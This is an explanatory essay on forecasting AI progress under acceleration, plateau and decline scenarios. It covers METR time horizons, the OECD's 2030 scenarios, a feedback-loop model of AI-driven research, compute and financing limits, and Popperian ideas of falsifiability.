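# Reasoning about AI progress when acceleration, plateau and decline cannot be ruled out

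## The three stories about AI progress and the ideas needed to weigh them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to follow one of three stories. Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve faster and faster, others expect improvement to level off, and others expect a decline in the systems' capabilities, in access to them or in funding. Nobody has fully measured the causes behind these stories, so people who read the same charts can still reach different forecasts.

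This matters because some decisions can't wait. For example, an official in an energy ministry may have to decide in early 2027 whether to guarantee a loan for a power station meant for data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. Construction takes six years and repayment another twenty. If AI progress speeds up, the station may be too small before it opens. If progress levels off, businesses may still need more power for years as they adopt existing systems, or the data-centre companies may cancel their orders. If investment collapses, taxpayers will own a power station with no customer. A legislator drafting liability rules for AI in medicine has much the same problem. Neither can find out which story is true before deciding, and if they wait two years, they are also betting that change will be slow.

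### A yardstick and a comparison case

Calling AI progress faster or slower requires a measure of progress and a trend to compare it with. The most common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

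The two hours in that figure refer to how long the tasks take a human expert. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

Steady continuation, the comparison case for all three stories, means that capability keeps improving at its recent rate. Progress would still be rapid, since a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows more than threefold in a year and almost 400-fold in five. It is also not obvious which rate counts as recent. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A return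 to threefold growth would be a marked slowdown from 2025 but normal by the longer record, so anyone who bets on continuation should first specify the rate.

### Acceleration, plateau and decline

According to the acceleration story, AI capability will soon improve faster than its recent trend, usually because AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a recent version, in which researchers use AI systems to find better training methods, and those methods produce better systems that speed up the researchers further. Cotra starts from METR's estimate that capability at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If the effect compounds, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the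 most capable people at most or all tasks. A doubled rate that lasted three years would also count as acceleration, and would disrupt most plans.

In the plateau story, improvement slows sharply or stops near some level for years. Existing methods might reach their limits, chips, electricity and training data might run short, or investors might become unwilling to pay more for smaller gains. A plateau can come at any level of capability. AI that levelled off in 2029, after three more years of rapid gains, would fit the story as well as AI that levelled off tomorrow, though the two would require very different amounts of generating capacity. A slowdown alone is not a plateau. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to threefold yearly growth, and capability would still climb steeply at that rate.

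The decline story is a forecast that AI capability, access to it or investment in it will fall. Capability is the least likely of the three to fall, because a trained model is a file, and a company that keeps the file and the computers to run it keeps the capability. Access can fall much more easily, because governments can restrict the best systems and companies can withdraw them or raise prices. Investment has fallen before, along with interest in the field, during the periods that researchers call AI winters. The three need not fall together. For example, funding could halve while cheaper training methods kept capability rising.

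### Four things that "AI progress" can mean

Many arguments about these stories arise because people are talking about different quantities, such as the best capability inside any laboratory and the capability of models the public can use. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns a company's internal progress. Its time-horizon page covers only public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. If companies began to hold back their strongest systems, the public record could flatten while progress in the laboratories sped up. If a company released a backlog all at once, the public record would seem to speed up even if progress in the laboratories had flattened.

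How much the economy uses AI does not depend only on how capable it is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can barely notice a jump in capability. GPT-5 correctly answered 99.6% of the questions on a competitive school mathematics exam, against 42% for its predecessor GPT-4o, yet users did not prefer it on a website where people compare models' answers. Some experts consulted for the paper thought that most people never bring problems hard enough to show the difference. Use could also keep growing after capability stopped rising, as businesses could spend years finding uses for the AI they already had.

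Investment in AI reflects what companies expect from it. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 projection that the five American companies with the highest capital spending would invest 736 billion dollars over 2025 and 2026. They read it as a sign that those companies expect returns from larger AI systems, but add that some of the spending may be for the computing power needed to serve existing customers. Spending could therefore stay high during a plateau in capability, at least until investors notice the plateau.

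Which quantity matters depends on the decision. The energy official cares about investment and use, and the power station could still turn out to be a bad bet even if capability soared. An agency worried about AI-designed weapons cares about the best system in any laboratory, even if nobody outside has heard of it.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The most systematic comparison of the possibilities is the same working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published in February 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and had an OECD expert group review the results. They arrived at four classes of scenario, which they made concrete by extending the time horizons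 of 2025 to the middle of 2030 under four different rules. The table gives the outcome for software tasks at 50% success, along with the past technology they offer as a parallel.

| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double its 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
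| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

Days and months here include all 24 hours of each day, so a month is 43,830 minutes, or about eighteen working weeks of 40 hours. The paper does not extend the trend past one month, citing doubt that the measure still means anything there.

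Hobbs and colleagues describe the 10% in the last row as relatively arbitrary, and nobody had measured it. They also tried other values, which gave dates spanning ten years. If each doubling came 30% faster than the one before, the capabilities of the acceleration scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no speeding-up they would arrive in 2037.

The authors conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios, and they deliberately assign no probabilities. The specialists mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", with low confidence, and all of them found a wide range plausible. A scenario that cannot be discounted has a more than negligible probability, which could be 3% or 60%, so the table does not show that the four are equally likely.

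Hobbs and colleagues also left out decline. The lowest of their four scenarios is a standstill, and they mention a collapse in investment only as one possible cause of it. They do not claim that their list is complete, and they note that the scenarios can follow one another, for instance rapid progress until 2027 and then a plateau. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also leaves out decline, sorting its futures into progress that has slowed, continued or taken off.

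### What 2026 did to the "stalls" scenario

The paper's evidence stops in October 2025, which matters a great deal for its lowest scenario, "Progress stalls". In that scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with a ceiling of about four hours on software tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR would have had no reason to post that notice unless estimates were approaching 16 hours, four times the OECD ceiling. The scenario's main numerical assumption, a halt soon after 2025, had therefore failed within months of publication.

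Other parts of the "progress stalls" scenario have held up better. In it, AI systems still rely on people for detailed instructions and review, and struggle with new and open-ended problems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues also described two variants of the scenario, one in which coding tools keep improving while general ability does not, and one in which simple AI agents do. Someone defending the scenario could fall back on one of these, although the coding-tool variant assumes that systems cannot string tasks together over long periods, and the longer time horizons count against that.

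AI progress did not stall at its 2025 level, but the plateau story is still possible because progress could level off at the higher level of 2026 or above it.

In December 2026, AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer, above all in programming and mathematics. They are still improving there, and METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The systems are weaker at work that calls for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that benchmark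 trends implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records of its own research work.

### Priors, evidence and odds

The OECD paper gives no probabilities, so the energy official has to find some or decide without them. Finding them takes a few ideas from probability theory, which are simpler than they sound. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

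A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a particular piece of evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the official considers only acceleration and steady continuation, and gives acceleration a 20% chance and continuation 80%. The prior odds of acceleration against continuation are then 1 to 4.

Now a laboratory announces that it developed its newest model in half the usual time. The official thinks such an announcement is 60% likely if progress is accelerating and 20% likely if it is merely continuing, since companies sometimes get lucky or exaggerate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

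Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. For the official they are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 3 to 4, which makes the probability of acceleration 3/7, about 43%. A colleague who began at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and who gives the announcement the same likelihood ratio, ends at 3 to 19, or about 14%. The two still disagree, although neither has made a mistake. If the news had been a record score on a popular test, which is 90% likely under both stories, the likelihood ratio would have been 1, and even an impressive score would have left everyone's odds unchanged.

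Priors often come from counting. A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to be worth counting, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. Suppose the official finds 40 power stations whose builders relied on forecasts of fast-growing demand, and in 10 of those cases the demand never came. The base rate of disappointment is 25%. But among the 8 stations that served a single industry, demand failed to appear in 4, so the base rate for that narrower class is 50%. Both figures are correct, and the official still has to judge which class the new station belongs to.

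The historical parallels in the OECD table are single cases, so they don't provide a base rate. Passenger aircraft show that a fast-improving technology can level off within a few decades. Estimating how often this happens requires counting many technologies, including those that kept improving.

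## What would have to happen for AI progress to speed up, level off or fall back

A forecast that AI progress will speed up, level off or fall back needs to state a mechanism, which is a chain of causes that leads from present conditions to the predicted path and includes measurable quantities. Without one, an energy official weighing a loan guarantee has nothing to check. Someone who expects AI progress to stall soon should be able to say what will limit it and roughly how far away that limit is, and someone who expects runaway progress should be able to explain what would sustain it.

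### The feedback loop behind acceleration

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power (compute) and partly by finding better training methods. The usual measure of the methods is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The acceleration scenario depends on better AI helping to find better training methods, which then produce better AI.

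Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this loop with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

yearly gain in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, which combines the work of human researchers, the work of AI agents and the compute that both use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly extra effort raises output, and β (beta) describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

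growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. Companies have kept growth steady by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose that AI does part of the research, so that each 1% rise in A raises R by k%. R is then proportional to A^k, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λk−β). With no extra people or chips, growth speeds up only if that exponent is positive, which means:

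(λ/β) × k > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort. If λ and β are both 1, the return is 1. In that case, if k is 0.5, the growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled. If k is 1.5, the growth rate has doubled by then and is still rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

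A company whose loop is well below the threshold for an explosion could still improve its models much faster than before. If companies also keep adding people and chips at their usual rate, the equation implies that growth in efficiency settles at 1/(1−s) times the rate it would have without AI's help, where s is the left-hand side of the condition. When s is 0.5, the growth rate doubles and then stays at that level.

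### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the threshold the industry is on. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Past models gained about 6.5 index points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. This puts the threshold at 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra index point, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach it.

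Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. In 2026, Anthropic staff put their own gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

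That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. The listed estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may have more than tripled, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

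| Quantity | Public estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 10 times a year | Few reliable figures for training compute since 2024 |
| Growth in research inputs | About 3 times a year for staff and for chips | No public breakdown of spending between people, experiments and AI agents |
| Capability gained from efficiency | 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold rise | Assumes that new algorithms help equally at every scale |
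| Research effort gained from capability | About 9% per index point | Based on staff estimates of their own productivity |
| How far extra labour can replace experiments | None | The one attempt cited was inconclusive |

The gap in the first row narrowed a little in December 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the compute, they underestimated how much of the improvement came from algorithms, which favours the acceleration story. But the disclosure doesn't cover all of the year's models, and a user replying in the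 LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to train the final model.

### How scarce computing power can block the loop

Researchers usually have to test ideas for better training methods, and the tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If AI agents produce many more ideas but the number of chips stays the same, much of the extra testing has to wait.

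How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. Cotra assumes that it partly can, and that research effort is the product of the square roots of labour and experimental compute. On that assumption, making researchers ten times as productive without adding compute raises research effort only about 3.2-fold. If research instead needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, a team that can test only 100 ideas a week gains nothing from generating 1,000. A shortage of compute lowers k in the equation, so a loop that starts above the threshold can drop below it as the shortage worsens.

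Cotra used the square-root assumption to work backwards from METR's finding that capability at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast. Because training compute also contributes to capability, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to produce that speedup. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour productivity, which Cotra raised to about tenfold because the easy discoveries are also running out faster. Anthropic staff had informally reported gains of about twelvefold. The similar figures lend the estimate some support, but both are uncertain and the square-root rule is a guess.

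EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey that gives some evidence on the trade-off. To keep the best coding agents, the median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the extreme case of fixed proportions, in which a team that lost 30% of its compute would lose 30% of its output however capable its agents were. But they are weaker evidence than real choices would be, because the trade was hypothetical.

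Compute could also hold back the loop because some algorithms only help in large training runs. If so, a laboratory that found better methods without acquiring more chips would gain less from them than past trends suggest. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for acceleration but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the result much. This is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

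### What the companies' own records show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

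OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. The figures also don't measure how much total research output rises when the agents get better, which the equation depends on. Doubling the success rate on monitoring adds little to that output if researchers were mostly waiting for something else.

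In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour, but high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives outsiders a date to check.

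Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran this figure through several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

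The most direct evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

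Even a confirmed doubling in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would not settle the main question of whether that rate will keep rising. As the equation showed, a loop at about half the threshold strength can double the rate and then hold it there, but a loop above the threshold can also double it on the way to much faster growth. The 9% estimate of Cunningham and colleagues is about 60% of their threshold, which would eventually make efficiency grow a little over twice as fast.

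### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate dates for the loop. Its model has three stages. The first extends the trend in time horizons until AI systems can do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, AI takes over research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the third, AI research either speeds up sharply or runs into diminishing returns.

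The stages share one loop. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute produces AI with better taste, better taste gets more out of each experiment, and the results raise software efficiency. Better taste alone can make the loop run away if each doubling of effective compute doubles taste more than β times. This is the threshold from the equation, with taste in place of research effort. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameter values that give a 38% chance of crossing it.

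In the model, progress can be fast even without crossing the threshold, because hiring and chip purchases also continue. With Lifland's parameter values, the median simulation takes five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median forecast is two years, and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's is one and a half, because both also weigh considerations that the model leaves out.

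The dates depend heavily on a few inputs. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the group's previous model, in large part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. Changing one of them alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, and it plays the same role as the arbitrary 10% in the OECD's acceleration scenario. METR's alternative has eight parameters and omits that one, which makes it easier to inspect but not necessarily more accurate.

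### Limits that could level progress off

The case for a plateau rests on several limits rather than a single equation. Any of them could slow progress, and people who expect a plateau disagree about which will matter first.

**Chips.** Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold. The largest training runs cannot outgrow the total supply forever, but at those rates a run that used 1% of the world's AI chips today would not need all of them for about 15 years. Runs would reach the limit much sooner if chip production slowed. The best counterargument to a chip limit is Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models of fairly modest size. Defenders of a chip limit can answer that finding the algorithms behind those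 models also took many chips.

Power shortages seem more likely to delay data centres than to cap AI capability, although a long enough series of delays would look like a plateau. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and 85 billion dollars' worth over three years. But five companies alone expected to invest 736 billion dollars over 2025 and 2026, and companies can build elsewhere.

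Growth in AI research spending has to slow at some point unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. A research budget of 100 billion dollars that tripled every year would reach 24 trillion dollars after five years, close to the annual output of the United States. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) cites the leading companies' revenue as evidence against an early slowdown. That revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 for which Todd had data. Such revenue can pay for more chips, but companies still finance much of their spending from outside investment, which depends on expectations and can stop while revenue is rising.

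Some researchers argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, progress could slow, because filtering out bad text helps a great deal the first time and little after that. Others reply that companies now make much of their training material by setting models tasks and rewarding correct answers, and that AI systems can help design the tasks. This works best where a computer can check the result. In areas such as legal strategy or hospital management, someone still has to decide what a good answer is, so good examples may remain scarce.

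**Diminishing returns.** Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI appears to follow the same pattern, which the equation already allows for through β. So far, effort has grown fast enough to compensate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on its index growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

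That speed-up could be temporary. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning faster than everything else once it takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

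Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a burst of progress to end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, training still needs half the original amount. Progress is rapid while AI improves the first process, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second. An observer in the middle of the burst would see acceleration, even though the same mechanism was about to produce a plateau.

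AI progress could slow for political reasons if a government restricted training or companies chose to slow down. Narrow restrictions may delay progress less than they appear to, as an example from OpenAI suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the number of chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A limit on all large-scale training would be harder to get around, but also harder to agree on.

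**Feedback from the real world.** In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that the last two are limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to test cars on real roads, learn from what went wrong, and expand as the safety record improved. More intelligent systems would still need that road testing. Much of what a business knows is also unwritten, so an AI system can learn it only by doing the work under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless share many of the near-term expectations in *AI 2027*.

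The best reply is that AI research needs less of this feedback than most work. Researchers can test a new training method inside a data centre, without waiting for regulators or customers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, the loop can take off in narrow capabilities while broad ones lag.

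If the reply is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is little help in predicting whether progress inside laboratories will slow, but it still applies to economic use, which the energy official cares about most. The reply is weaker for some parts of AI research than for others. Agents are good at monitoring a training run, where problems show up in the data, but it can take years to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

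### Four kinds of decline

Many causes of a decline would leave the best existing AI system as capable as before, but would change who can use it, how much companies invest, or how good the next model is.

A collapse in financing is the most familiar way AI progress could decline. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and noted that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If profits disappoint, lenders might ask for higher interest or stop lending, which could lead companies to cancel data centres and cut research budgets. The Bank warned that such stress could spread but did not forecast that it would.

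During the AI winter of the 1970s, the British government cut most of its support for AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and companies gave up some of their expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, because they were too expensive to maintain. Fewer people were willing to pay for the programs, even though they were as capable as before.

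A modern collapse would probably go the same way. Bankrupt companies could sell their models, and a buyer would keep running any model whose customers covered the cost of electricity and chips. The best available capability would fall only if nobody could afford to run the top models or if nobody replaced worn-out chips. A milder crash would stop companies from developing the next generation of models, so capability would level off while investment declined.

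Companies can also withhold their strongest models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Withholding a model widens the gap between what the laboratory and the public can use, but the public's best option gets worse only if the company also withdraws a model it had already released. A hospital that relied on the withdrawn model would then experience a decline, even while capability in the laboratory kept rising.

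Some developers remove capabilities on purpose. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so users still got a model that was better at hacking than the last one. Deliberate removal would lower the best existing capability only if the developer of the leading model did it and also gave up the stronger version. Any other developers with similar models would have to do the same.

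Finally, AI systems could get worse by learning from text that other AI systems wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on the output of the one before. Errors built up, rare kinds of text disappeared, and later models became much worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that the damage stayed limited when AI-written text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Developers are closer to this second case because they can keep their old data. They can also test a new model before release and return to the previous one if the new one is worse. Contaminated data could make improvement slower or more expensive, but it cannot damage existing models.

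### How completely each story has been specified

The scores below rate how well people have specified each story, not how likely it is, so a story with a high score can still be wrong. Better data would improve some of the scores. For instance, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs and how they divide their compute, which are two of the gaps in the acceleration story.

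| Story | Stated causes | Measured quantities | Dated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Strong. One feedback loop, written as an equation | Partial. Capability and some inputs have estimates, but the effect of better AI on total research output is close to a guess | Strong. OpenAI aims for an automated researcher by March 2028, and METR's simpler model points to nearly full automation around 2032 |
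| Plateau | Partial. Many plausible limits, with no agreement on which comes first | Partial. Growth in chips, training compute and revenue has estimates, but the height of the ceiling does not | Weak. *METR Time Horizons* expected slower growth from 2026 or 2027, which would still be rapid |
| Decline | Partial. The financing chain is clear, but most other causes leave the best capability intact | Weak. Bond sales and single test scores, with no estimate of how far capability or access would fall | None. The Bank of England's warning has no date attached |

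## What it means to call a forecast unfalsifiable

Forecasters have put few dates on the plateau story and none on the decline story, and critics often dismiss such forecasts as unfalsifiable. They say the same about acceleration. The word covers at least four different complaints:

- No possible observation would conflict with the claim.
- An observation could conflict with it, but only after people have had to make their decision.
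- When an observation does conflict with it, its defenders change a side assumption or a definition.
- A rival claim predicts the same observations for now.

A forecast that nothing could contradict needs rewriting, but two rival forecasts that agree until 2029 may both be good claims that can only be tested against each other later. Some versions of these stories are easy to falsify. The OECD's "stalls" scenario capped time horizons at four hours, and it failed within months.

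### Claims that nothing could contradict

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this view to the contrast he saw between relativity and psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed very unlikely under the older physics, and the theory would have failed if astronomers had observed otherwise in 1919. Popper thought no human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. His remedy was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

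Psychoanalysis, Popper's example of an unfalsifiable theory, may have been a bad choice. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Freud had said a phobia in someone with a normal sexual life would refute one of his theories. Before calling a theory unfalsifiable, it is worth checking whether its defenders have already said what would refute it.

People who expect a plateau often say that every exponential becomes an S-curve, meaning growth that starts out exponential, then slows and approaches a ceiling. No record of growth could contradict this, because nobody can watch growth continue forever. The claim is probably true, since nothing physical can keep doubling indefinitely. But it fits AI leveling off next year as well as after forty more doublings, so it doesn't help the energy official estimate power demand in 2033.

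"The next breakthrough will come" has the same weakness, because no quiet period is long enough to refute it. Adding a rate makes it testable. Suppose one forecaster gives a breakthrough a 20% chance each year, and another thinks none is coming. A quiet year is 80% likely if the first is right and 100% likely if the second is, so each quiet year multiplies the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second by 0.8. Ten quiet years would cut those odds to about a ninth.

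Popper warned against treating trends as laws. A trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a forecaster has to say what those conditions are. Most predictions in the natural sciences are conditional, with the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Someone who expects a plateau could predict, for example, that if companies stop increasing training compute, capability will grow half as fast within two years.

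Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, since predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it. His argument rules out saying what the next breakthrough in AI will be, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often breakthroughs come.

### Claims that people rescue after a failed prediction

A failed prediction rarely shows which assumption was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions, such as how the instruments work. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which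 led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Rescuing a theory is therefore sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes how Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, distinguished good rescues from bad ones. In his account, scientists protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. A programme degenerates if its defenders only explain failures afterwards, or if their new predictions keep failing.

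Suppose public AI models barely improve in 2027, and someone who had forecast acceleration replies that companies are withholding their best systems. The forecaster may well be right. The reply becomes a good defense of the forecast if the forecaster also predicts that the next public release will make up for the missing progress, and it does. If the release disappoints and the forecaster offers another excuse, such as a shortage of chips or a badly designed test, the forecast is degenerating.

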